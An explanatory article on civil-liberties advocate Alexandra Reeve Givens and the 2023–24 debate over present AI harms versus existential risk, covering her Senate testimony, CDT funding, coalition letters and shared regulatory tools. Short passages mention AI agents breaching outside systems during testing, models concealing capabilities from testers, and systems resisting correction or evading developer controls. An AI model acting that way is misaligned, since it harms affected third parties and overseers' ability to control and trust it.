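# Alexandra Reeve Givens on Present Harms and Existential Risk from AI

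## Who is Alexandra Reeve Givens, and what was the dispute she entered?

Alexandra Reeve Givens is a lawyer who has headed the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, since 2020. Since 2023 she has argued that concern about long-term or existential risk from AI should not delay action on the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud.

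Existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are injuries that AI systems already in use cause to people, such as a biased hiring decision, a wrongful arrest after a false face match, or a scam run with a cloned voice. In 2023, researchers, company heads and advocates argued publicly over which of the two deserved governments' attention, and over whether talk of extinction was itself doing damage. Givens entered the dispute with a background in civil-rights and consumer law, and testified to Senate committees while it was going on.

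### Career and work at CDT

Givens began as a litigator at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, according to *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, a biographical page from the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. She then became a chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where her issues included innovation, consumer protection, net neutrality and online speech. After the Senate, she was the founding executive director of Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law & Policy and helped lead a drive to train "public interest technologists", graduates with technical skills who would work in government or nonprofits.

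CDT has employed her since then. Jerry Berman and four colleagues founded it in 1994, and its early fights were over wiretapping rules and online censorship. Its lawyers, policy experts and technologists lobby legislators and file court briefs in the United States and Europe. They also advise technology companies on their policies and products, which is why people often ask about CDT's funding.

Givens has expanded CDT's work on disability. In an October 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How A.I. Could Hurt Your Cause*, she said that a decade of good work had connected technology policy to racial justice, but that disability, LGBTQ rights and age discrimination tended to come second. She wanted groups that speak for affected people to have a say without having to become experts in AI.

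In the same interview she described the harms that worried her as "evolutionary, not revolutionary". On this account, discrimination is old, but AI increases its scale and makes it harder to see. One system can carry the same bias across a whole industry, and the people it turns away may never learn that they were discriminated against. The published interview contains no question about extinction, so the phrase is not evidence of her view on that risk. One remedy she discussed was the impact assessment, a documented review of how an AI system may affect people, made before and during its use. She pointed to environmental law as a source of ideas, and noted that people were still debating how well environmental assessments work.

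### Who pays for CDT

When the Chronicle interviewed Givens, CDT reported getting nearly half of its funding from foundations and about a third from corporations, including Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The interviewer asked how a group with such donors stays independent. Givens replied that civil-society organisations set norms that shape what companies do, that CDT sees its advice to companies as a service, and that it "feels right" for them to put some money towards it. She said that the company gifts come without restrictions, that CDT's range of funders keeps it from depending on any one firm, and that internal policies leave staff free to take their own positions. As an example, she said CDT had led a coalition of more than 90 organisations against Apple, a donor for years, over changes to its privacy policies. The interviewer also raised her husband's job at the chip maker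 Nvidia. She said he works on business operations, not policy, and that Nvidia had not been a donor.

CDT's *Financials* page, updated in July 2025, gives newer, unaudited figures. CDT took in about $10.5 million in 2024. Foundations gave $5.8 million, which CDT rounds to 56 percent, and corporations gave $2.5 million, or 24 percent. Most of the rest came from events, individual donors and court-directed settlement funds. Google, Meta, the Ford and Knight foundations and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative each gave at least $500,000. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000. Two of the companies that build the most advanced models gave much less, with OpenAI giving at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* grant page lists general-support grants of $750,000 in 2023 and another $1.2 million in 2025, each spread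 over about three years.

So the corporate share looks smaller than it did in 2023, though Google and Meta alone still supplied roughly a tenth of the 2024 total. CDT states that its supporters have no influence or control over its projects or priorities, which a donor list cannot confirm. The Apple protest is better evidence because it was public and put some strain on a relationship with a funder, but it is a single case and concerned privacy rather than AI.

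### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The 2023 dispute centered on two short documents. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter targeted what people now call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

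The letter covered both near-term and existential concerns. Its signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, whether all jobs should be automated, and whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The policies they proposed included new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm and watermarks for synthetic media. Many people who worked on present harms also wanted these policies.

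Some of them rejected the letter anyway, most pointedly scholars whose work it cited. Its first footnote listed *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days. They agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Gebru's institute, DAIR, published their reply as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. According to its summary, the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.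 In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that being able to ignore harms already under way was a privilege that not everyone has.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the other document, a single sentence for signature: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. CDT's two largest company donors of 2024 therefore differed on the statement, which makes it hard to guess CDT's position on extinction from its funding.

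The press release also called it crucial to address the negative effects that people around the world were already feeling, but the signatories had put their names only to the sentence, and that was what critics attacked. A columnist in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) thought it repeated one of the most criticised features of the pause letter by drawing attention towards possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. Bender was harsher, accusing "AI bros" of pointing at a monster so that nobody would look at their data theft, their energy use and the biases their systems spread, in a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

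### Two senses of "AI safety"

The dispute soon extended to the language governments used. In the broad sense, "AI safety" means protection from every kind of AI harm, including discrimination. In the narrow sense, it means protection from catastrophic misuse of advanced models or loss of control over them. Someone who lost a job because of a faulty screening tool may reasonably feel that the narrow sense excludes the harm she suffered.

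Both senses appear in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction the British government published before hosting the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government conceded that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and defined it very broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to individuals or whole nations. It then narrowed the agenda to frontier AI and two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems that no longer follow human intentions. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and domestic policy, while insisting that it did not mean to minimise them.

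That division of labour is defensible, because a two-day meeting of about 100 people cannot cover everything and other forums were already working on bias. Those on the other side worried that the new money and institutions would follow the narrow sense of safety. In March 2024 CDT, the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and other organisations wrote to the US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, about the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the signatories expected the institute to keep a "broad view" of AI safety and did not want emerging concerns to overshadow well-known harms. These terms are the coalition's and should not be quoted as Givens's own.

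### Three claims that critics ran together

The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms can rest on any of three separate claims. Writers in 2023 often moved between them within a paragraph. The claims need different evidence and lead to different policies, so it matters which one someone holds.

Some critics held that existential risk from AI is not real, but they tended to assert this through their choice of adjectives rather than argue for it. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, contrasted the "real risks" AI poses to society with "long-term imagined risks". A June 2023 editorial, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, ended by contrasting narratives about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian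 Matthew Connelly objected to the editorial's conclusion in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). To show that the risk is unreal, a critic would have to explain what future systems could do and why people could always stop them.

Others accepted that the risk existed but ranked it lower. Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, made this argument in a statement for the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings that US Senate leaders held with outside experts in autumn 2023. She wrote that a doomsday situation was "to be sure, a risk", but that lawmakers should concentrate on urgent problems and that the public mostly worried about issues like AI in hiring and health care. She also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that everyone could see their effects on people and societies.

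The fullest argument for the lower ranking is *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), which appeared on the day of the extinction statement. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. But Lazar and his co-authors supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, risks already causing concentrated harm should come first, and governments could reduce those risks without waiting for any breakthrough. They also saw little reason to be confident that a society unwilling to do the hard work on current AI would handle future AI well.

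That last step is persuasive whatever one thinks of extinction. The ranking is less secure because it depends on an assumption about timing. The case for putting dangerous future systems second weakens the sooner they arrive or the longer it takes to prepare for them. Unlike someone who thinks existential risk isn't real, a person who ranks the risks this way should therefore be ready to change the order as AI advances.

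The remaining claim is about crowding out, meaning that attention, money or lawmaking spent on one risk reduces what is spent on another. This claim doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Someone could think the danger grave and near, and still believe that warnings about it keep the victims of biased software from getting a hearing in Congress. *Nature*'s editorial writers offered two mechanisms. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry, and that it also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Lazar and colleagues similarly warned that industry leaders had proposed rules for rogue AI that would entrench their own position. Bender's tweet also alleged intent, though displacement can happen without anyone intending it.

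One would test for crowding out by looking at news coverage, grants and bills, not at estimates of what AI can do. The policy implications also differ. If existential risk is unreal, governments should spend nothing on it, and if it is real but less urgent, they should fund work on it after more pressing problems. But someone whose only complaint is crowding out could be content with a large programme on catastrophic risk, provided it had its own budget and staff and work on discrimination kept moving.

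Some participants wanted attention paid to both present harms and future risks. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which held that both present-day harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention". Brauner and Chan (2023), who were on the side more worried about catastrophe, also called for attention to both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Good will on either side doesn't settle the factual question of whether legislators and reporters have time for both.

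## What did Givens say about existential risk and present harms?

Givens testified about AI before the public dispute began. On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter, she told a Senate committee about software that had already caused people to lose jobs and benefits. On 13 June, two weeks after the extinction statement, she testified to another Senate panel and this time mentioned existential risk by name.

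### The March hearing

Her main example in March was hiring. Her written statement, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), describes software that screens résumés, scores recorded interviews or rates applicants through online games. Vendors often build these tools by looking for traits shared by a company's "successful" employees, so a company that has mostly promoted men may end up with software that favors men. Amazon scrapped a tool it was developing after finding that it marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams. Another tool gave higher scores to candidates named Jared who had the word "lacrosse" on their résumé. A researcher who answered an English-language automated interview in German was still rated a 73 percent personality match for the job.

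The interview tool failed in a different way, since it may not have measured anything relevant to the job. Givens used such cases to argue that bad software also hurts the employers who pay for it, because they get a product that doesn't work and may face lawsuits over it. She added that because one company usually designs the tool and many others use it, it is unclear who should keep testing it.

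Givens's worst example came from public benefits. She told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that design errors in MiDAS, Michigan's automated system, had led it to classify up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent (transcript, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). People already close to ruin had money taken from their wages and bank accounts, and some went bankrupt. The state paid victims millions of dollars after years of litigation. Givens asked for more guidance from federal agencies, care in government purchases of AI, and a law requiring companies to analyse and document high-risk systems before using them.

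The chairman, Gary Peters, closed by asking each witness what risks artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like abilities) posed and how likely it was in the near future. Givens left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues. She said such systems raise "many of the issues that we are already facing now, but simply supercharged". She argued that government therefore had to get the fundamentals right and become able to respond to current harms "for us to even begin to think about" the next generation of issues.

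This answer puts current systems before future ones more firmly than any of her other 2023 statements discussed here. Taken literally, it means that no one should think about later systems until they can deal competently with today's. That is too strong, since a government can audit benefits software and study future dangers in the same year. Givens was also speaking unscripted at the end of a hearing. It is more plausible that she meant regulators will be better prepared for advanced systems if they learn to test and question current ones. Lazar and his co-authors make a similar argument, that a society which neglects current AI is unlikely to handle future AI well.

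Peters was not reassured. He replied that the technology was moving too fast for Congress to wait and see what went wrong before regulating, as it had in the past. He wanted to think a few steps ahead.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, went further than Givens. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that artificial general intelligence "does not keep me up at night". He bet that more powerful systems would cause the same harms as existing ones, and said the committee's time was well spent on those harms. He presented this as an extension of Givens's answer, but she had said only that "many" of the issues would carry over.

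### What she told senators in June

The June hearing, held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, was on AI and human rights. The subcommittee's chairman, Jon Ossoff, raised existential risks. Crowell's *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists political destabilisation, weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity threats and unknown risks among them. Ossoff said in his opening remarks that he wanted Congress to understand "the full range of risks and potentials", according to the transcript in Office of Sen. Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Convenes Hearing on Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights*.

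Givens addressed the subject in a sentence at the end of the introduction to her written statement, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023). She wrote that while many people were discussing "long term existential risks", there were "concrete issues on which Congress and the U.S. government can act today". By acting on them, she added, the government could also show what it means to develop AI around democratic values and human rights.

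In this sentence, Givens ranks issues by how ready they are for action, without denying the long-term risks, calling them small, or accusing the people discussing them of doing harm. In her opening paragraph, she wrote that the world's attention was "rightly" on AI's possibilities and risks. Her use of "concrete" is somewhat critical, because it implies that the other discussion is abstract. But a danger can be grave even if it is hard to write a law about, and nothing in the sentence rules that out.

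In her conclusion, Givens wrote that "existential threats can also include threats to the fabric of society". Her examples were damage to individual rights, equality, economic mobility and informed public debate. She was adding to the usual meaning of the term, not replacing it, but she still stretched it a long way. An existential loss in the usual sense is permanent, and a society can repair most of the injuries she described, however serious. Readers who accept the wider usage may think the two sides were arguing about the same danger.

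Givens wanted Congress to require developers of AI systems with high-risk uses to disclose how they built the systems, to test them, and to share the results with an outside regulator. She wrote that such a law "need not foreclose" later regulation of "highly capable foundation models", the large general-purpose models that products like ChatGPT run on.

### Face recognition

The June testimony's fullest example is police use of face recognition. Randal Reid (spelled "Randel" in the testimony) spent six days in a Georgia jail because a system had misidentified him. Police were looking for someone else over a series of thefts in Louisiana, according to Courthouse News's account of the hearing. Givens told the senators that the known wrongful arrests were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". She explained in writing that police often hide their use of the technology, which makes her guess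 reasonable but also means that nobody can say how many other wrongful arrests there have been.

Givens traced such errors to several causes. Studies had repeatedly found that the software misidentifies women and people of color more often than white people and men. Many agencies set their systems to return several possible matches for every search, even when all of them have low confidence scores. Some officers alter the image before searching, or replace it with a sketch or a photograph of a celebrity who looks like the suspect. Poor lighting and awkward camera angles would cause mistakes even if engineers removed the bias.

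Better software would not solve the problem, in her view, because face recognition that works well is dangerous in another way. Iranian officials had announced that they would use it to find women who were not wearing the hijab "correctly". In Baltimore, police scanned the crowd protesting the death of Freddie Gray and arrested people who had outstanding warrants for unrelated offences. Accuracy makes this kind of use more effective. Givens therefore proposed limits on what police may do with the technology as well as standards for how well it must perform:

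1. Police would need a warrant, based on probable cause that the person they wanted to scan had committed a crime.
2. They could use face recognition only to investigate serious offences.
3. They would have to tell people they arrested that they had used it.
4. They could not arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone.
5. They could not run untargeted scans, which try to identify everyone who passes a camera.
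6. Independent testers would check the software in realistic conditions, and police could use only highly accurate algorithms that performed equally well across demographic groups.

The fourth rule is the most relevant to what happened to Reid. A warrant might not have helped him, since police with a picture of a thief can have probable cause about the person in the picture and still get the wrong name from the software. The warrant requirement and the ban on untargeted scans would do more for protesters. In a footnote, Givens said CDT supported a moratorium on face recognition while lawmakers worked out the proper restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's letter also asked for a pause, but on a much broader technology.

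In arguing against untargeted scanning, Givens wrote that pilot programs had produced "false positives of 81 to 96 percent". She did not say what these are percentages of, but her footnote cites two 2019 news reports on trials by London's Metropolitan Police. The figures make sense only as the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 faces and raise 25 alerts, of which 21 are mistaken. Then 84 percent of the alerts are false, but the system has misidentified only about 0.2 percent of the people scanned. The share of false alerts is still the right number for an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Her objection did not depend on the error rates, because she called untargeted scanning "unacceptable dragnet surveillance" even if they improved.

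### Fraud and the cloned voice

Fraud got less space in the June testimony, but another witness that day, Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, described an attempt to defraud her. She had answered a call from an unknown number on 20 January (the date given in Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts 'Terrorizing' Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony*) and heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and begging for help. A man then demanded $1 million, and later $50,000, which she was to bring in cash while riding in a van with a bag over her head. Before she could go, her husband told her that their daughter was safe with him. Courthouse News reported that the voice was an AI-generated clone.

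Givens wrote that generative AI would probably make fraud worse by making convincing text cheap to produce, scams more personal and familiar voices easy to imitate. Nine days later she spoke to the National AI Advisory Committee, outside experts who advise the federal government. In *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee* (2023), she again warned about fraud, saying that cheap generative tools could "dramatically increase the impact of fraud, exploitation, and mis- and disinformation", especially in elections and public health. She said agencies could act "now", and did not mention existential risk.

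The actions she named in those remarks would do little for someone in DeStefano's position. She asked agencies to defend against false information and to build up their own credibility as sources. She had given a similar example in her Senate testimony: only one in four official election websites used the trusted ".gov" domain, and the others were easier to imitate. Moving those sites to ".gov" would be inexpensive and sensible, but it wouldn't stop a caller with a cloned voice. For scams, her main answer was to enforce existing laws against fraud and extortion and have Congress look for gaps. According to Crowell, she also urged senators to work with agencies that already had jurisdiction, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. She said the courts would have to settle how far existing law reaches the company that made the voice-cloning tool.

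### "Evolutionary, not revolutionary"

Givens used the phrase in The Chronicle of Philanthropy in October 2023, eight days before she gave senators her *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) at one of the AI Insight Forums. In her next sentence, she explained that AI was different because it "has made the threats proliferate faster". She had made much the same point in June, when she wrote that none of the harms from deepfakes and scams was new, only cheaper, faster and more effective.

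This view of the harms supports her confidence in remedies. If a biased hiring tool is a new way of doing something the law already forbids, the government has statutes, agencies and decades of cases to start from. The same reasoning is much weaker when applied to advanced AI, as she applied it in her March answer. Some dangers of more capable systems may well be larger versions of present ones, and rules on testing and disclosure would help with those. But loss of control over a system that resists correction has no close precedent in civil-rights or consumer law. Someone who thinks this is the main danger will not expect years of work on résumé screening to prepare a regulator for it.

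### The argument and its missing premise

Givens never laid out her case as a formal argument. Put together from her statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems already harm people in documented ways.
2. Congress and federal agencies have remedies that they could adopt now.
3. Lawmakers' time is limited, so work on one risk can delay work on another.
4. Lawmakers should therefore act on present harms first.

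She states the first premise repeatedly, and the MiDAS case and Reid's arrest are good evidence for it. She also states the second, and Axios (2023), previewing the June hearing, reported that some experts thought workable policies were "within reach now". The support for the second premise is strong on face recognition, because more than a dozen states had already passed limits and a House bill from the previous year contained many of her rules. It is weaker on deepfakes. Givens herself warned that broad restrictions would quickly conflict with the First Amendment, and several of her proposals were for hearings, reports or a commission, which Congress could begin at once but which are mostly ways of finding out what to do.

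Givens does not state the third premise in her June testimony, so the reader has to supply it. Her March answer comes nearest to it, but there she described the government's ability to respond as scarce, not senators' hours. Another sign that she thought in terms of sequence comes from Marsha Blackburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The day after the June hearing, Blackburn (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate that Givens had called a national privacy law a foundation to lay before looking at guardrails for AI. But Blackburn was paraphrasing and wanted a privacy law herself, and Givens's written testimony contains no such ordering.

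Without the third premise, the argument supports only the conclusion that lawmakers should act on present harms now. Someone who fears extinction could fully accept that. To conclude that present harms should come first, one also has to assume that waiting does less harm with long-term risks, or that no measures against those risks are as ready to adopt. The second assumption was already doubtful in March, when Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, proposed eight steps on AI and national security to the same committee. Givens did not argue for either assumption in her testimony.

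Givens also did not say outright, in the testimony, remarks and interview discussed here, that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. The press report and the law firm's summary of her spoken answers in June don't record that claim either. Her choice of subject has a simpler explanation. In Washingtonian's *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says* (2026), she recalled seeing early on that the struggle for civil rights had become "a technology fight". A person can work on that fight for decades without holding any view about extinction. Her documented claim is about priority, and anyone who lists her alongside Bender or *Nature*'s editorial writers credits her with a further claim about how talk of extinction affects public attention.

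## How did she fit the two agendas together?

In June 2023 Givens told senators that a law on high-risk uses of AI need not rule out later rules for foundation models. Four months later she asked Congress for some of those rules. The request took up half a sentence in a statement mostly about other things, but it shows that her agenda included frontier AI. Two of the joint texts that CDT signed with other groups explain the link between present and future risks more fully than she did, but their wording is the coalitions' rather than hers alone.

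### The October 2023 statement

Givens wrote the statement for the AI Insight Forum on innovation, held on 24 October. Her theme was that rules on AI harms help American companies, and Givens again used the example of employers who buy hiring tools they cannot judge. She proposed that Congress do five things:

1. Require companies that design or deploy AI tools to audit them or carry out impact assessments.
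2. Set baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security.
3. Write separate laws for particular high-risk uses.
4. Make the federal government's own use of AI an example to other countries.
5. Pay for research on how to test AI systems and reduce the harm they do.

Frontier models come under the third item. Givens gave two examples of the laws she had in mind, one to address "the biosecurity and national security risks of emergent frontier models" and the other to address fraud and extortion with deepfake audio and video.

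This goes further than her answer to Gary Peters in March, in which she put current harms first. In October she put a law on frontier models next to a law on scams and did not say that either should wait. But she didn't say what the frontier law should contain, or mention loss of control or extinction. Her category of high-risk uses covers someone asking a model for help with a pathogen, but a law organised around uses could miss a system that escapes its developer's control during training, before it has any users.

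She gave much more detail on audits. Companies would have to repeat them in the setting where people use the system, and could not simply certify their own compliance with a vague standard. She also wanted the results to reach regulators, the public and the people the system is used to assess.

At the end of the statement she cited a letter that 87 public interest organisations, including CDT, had sent to Congress a week earlier. The text is in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023), a press release. The signatories wrote that the risks of AI "are not theoretical" and listed biased hiring tools, lost benefits, fraud, wrongful arrests, threats to creative workers, and the energy and water that large models consume. They did not discuss frontier models, weapons or extinction.

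Givens told senators that the coalition had urged them to "prioritize" the ways AI was already affecting society. This was a little stronger than the coalition's letter, which used the word "consider", though the signatories also hoped that future hearings and laws would "center these issues". Her own proposals were broader than the coalition's and added a request for frontier legislation.

CDT had opened its AI Governance Lab the day before the forum. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's newsletter *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), the Lab would work directly with AI companies, support public interest groups and advise policymakers on standards. Kevin Bankston and Miranda Bogen led the Lab. Bogen had come from Meta, where she advised teams building AI systems. She explained the reasoning behind the Lab a few weeks later at a Washington event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's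 *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023). She said that governments were moving from principles to details, and that someone other than the companies needed to help decide how to evaluate these systems. People who know how to evaluate a model are useful to both agendas, though CDT did not set up the Lab specifically to work on catastrophic risk.

### Bletchley Park and the groundwork argument

CDT took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is less clear whether Givens went. The UK government listed organisations, not people, and CDT's newsletter said only that CDT would participate as a civil society delegate. CDT also held its annual benefit in Washington on the evening of 2 November, the summit's second day, which would have made the trip awkward but not impossible.

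On the first day of the summit, seven organisations and five individuals attending it issued a joint statement, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). CDT signed it and Givens did not sign separately. The signatories called on governments to regulate "the full range of risks", including those already affecting the public. They argued that experts already knew how to tackle many present harms, and that doing so now was "the critical groundwork needed to address potential risks" further off. They wrote that society would be underprepared for future problems without institutions, laws and powers fit for current ones.

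They named three parts of this groundwork: independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability and redress when things go wrong, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They also wanted research that informs policy to be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers to set the terms of evaluators' access to systems.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, was one of the signatories. Its signature is good evidence that a person can worry about catastrophe and still accept the groundwork argument. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety also attended the summit but did not sign, and the communique doesn't show whether anyone asked them to.

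The communique's signatories said that frontier harms may have motivated the summit and that existing systems were already doing damage. Readers can easily mistake the communique for a rejection of work on frontier models, partly because of how one signatory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, presented it. The institute's website introduction, in *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), described it as a call to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models", a contrast that does not appear in the agreed text.

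At the Brookings event, Bogen said the invited groups had feared that the summit's framing was too narrow and were "pleasantly surprised" when participants acknowledged present-day issues. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, told the same audience she had personally led a discussion of societal harms, including bias and disinformation. Bogen also thought the summit date had pushed governments to publish AI policies. That week the White House released its executive order on AI, and its budget office released long-delayed guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. If she was right, a British summit on frontier risk helped speed up rules on ordinary government software.

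### The letter to NIST

In March 2024 CDT and 20 other organisations applied the groundwork argument to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its new AI Safety Institute in a letter (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo*, 2024). They asked for a broad view of AI safety and accepted that novel risks deserved some attention, but not "at the expense of" work on harms that people already suffered.

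The signatories called testing before deployment, explainability, impact assessment, continued measurement and the repair of harm "evergreen" principles. They argued that an agency that learned to apply these principles to discrimination could also apply them to new threats, such as an AI system hijacking critical infrastructure. They concluded that NIST's work on current harms and its study of future ones "need not detract" from each other.

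The signatories also raised a point missing from Givens's testimony, that NIST faced budget cuts and might have to make "hard choices" about what its institute did first. An agency with a fixed number of staff has to divide them between competing risks. A larger budget would ease the problem. In April more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund NIST's AI request in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which organised the appeal with the Center for AI Safety and Public Knowledge, among others.

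The coalition was more sceptical about existential risk than Givens had been. Its members wrote that the evidence remained "in many ways speculative", and added in a footnote that research on such risks was often unempirical. They had a point about quality, since much of that research in early 2024 relied on argument or on tests whose results were hard to interpret. But we should expect few measurements of an event that has never happened, and the shortage doesn't show that the event is unlikely. The footnote is the coalition's, and CDT's contact for the letter was Bogen, not Givens.

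### On a board with Altman and Amodei

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed Givens to its new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the 22 members. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both signed the extinction statement the year before. The board also included the heads of two civil rights organisations, Damon Hewitt and Maya Wiley, and executives from an airline, an oil company and several chip makers.

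The board's job was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and transport. This was common ground between people who worry about advanced AI, who would see a grid failure as a catastrophe, and everyone else, who would see it as an ordinary public-safety matter. After the first meeting, Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary who had chosen the members, said they had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. CDT's coalition had wanted this broad sense of safety from NIST, although Mayorkas did not credit the idea to any one member. Givens's seat shows that she was willing to advise on AI security alongside the heads of frontier companies, but it is little evidence of her view of extinction, which was not the board's subject.

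### Which tools serve both agendas?

The groundwork argument is partly about tools, some of which transfer between the two kinds of risk much better than others.

Independent testing for present harms carries over in part to existential risk. To check a hiring program for bias, an auditor compares the rates at which it passes different groups. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.6, and US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This arithmetic can't show whether a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Testing for that requires biologists, possibly secret information, and a way to tell whether the model is concealing what it can do. But both kinds of tester need access to the system, independence from the company that built it, and a regulator with power to act on a bad result. Bletchley's signatories asked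 for all of these. These institutional arrangements transfer better than the testing methods, but the NIST coalition based its case mainly on methods.

The timing of testing also matters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI companies had disclosed new cases that month of agents breaching outside systems during testing. A duty to test before release would not have prevented these breaches. The communique's demand for independent testing "at all stages" fits the problem better than the NIST letter's "pre-deployment testing", provided someone also checks how safely the developer runs its tests.

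Incident reporting may be the best example of a shared tool, though neither coalition asked for it by name. Both kinds of harm are easy to hide. Givens had told senators that police often conceal their use of face recognition, and a company can keep quiet about a model that evaded its controls. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Those laws cover the most powerful models, so they would not require a police department to report a wrongful arrest that began with an ordinary face-matching product. But legislators can reuse their design, which sets out who has to report, how soon, to whom, and with what protection for employees who speak up.

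Liability works well when the victims can be found and the company can pay. Michigan paid the victims of MiDAS, and the owner of a computer system that an AI agent broke into could sue in much the same way. The threat of a lawsuit weakens as the possible damage grows, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. For extinction it fails altogether, because no one would be left to sue. The "harm remediation" on the NIST coalition's list would fail too, because it repairs damage after the fact and extinction is permanent.

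Other tools serve only one agenda. A bias audit can show that a résumé screener marks down women, but it can't help a regulator judge whether a frontier model will obey its operators. Limits on training address existential risk but not present harms. Lau and colleagues reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but the pause did not change the software that employers and police departments had already bought, and even the strictest training limit anyone has proposed would not have kept Randal Reid out of jail.

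The groundwork argument is right that the two agendas share many legal tools and institutions, but it is weaker as a case for addressing present harms first. Three states have written frontier laws without first solving discrimination by hiring software, which suggests that work on present harms helps frontier regulation but is not a precondition for it. If dangerous systems arrive before the shared institutions exist, regulators will also need some measures designed only for those systems.

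### From safety to security, 2025 and 2026

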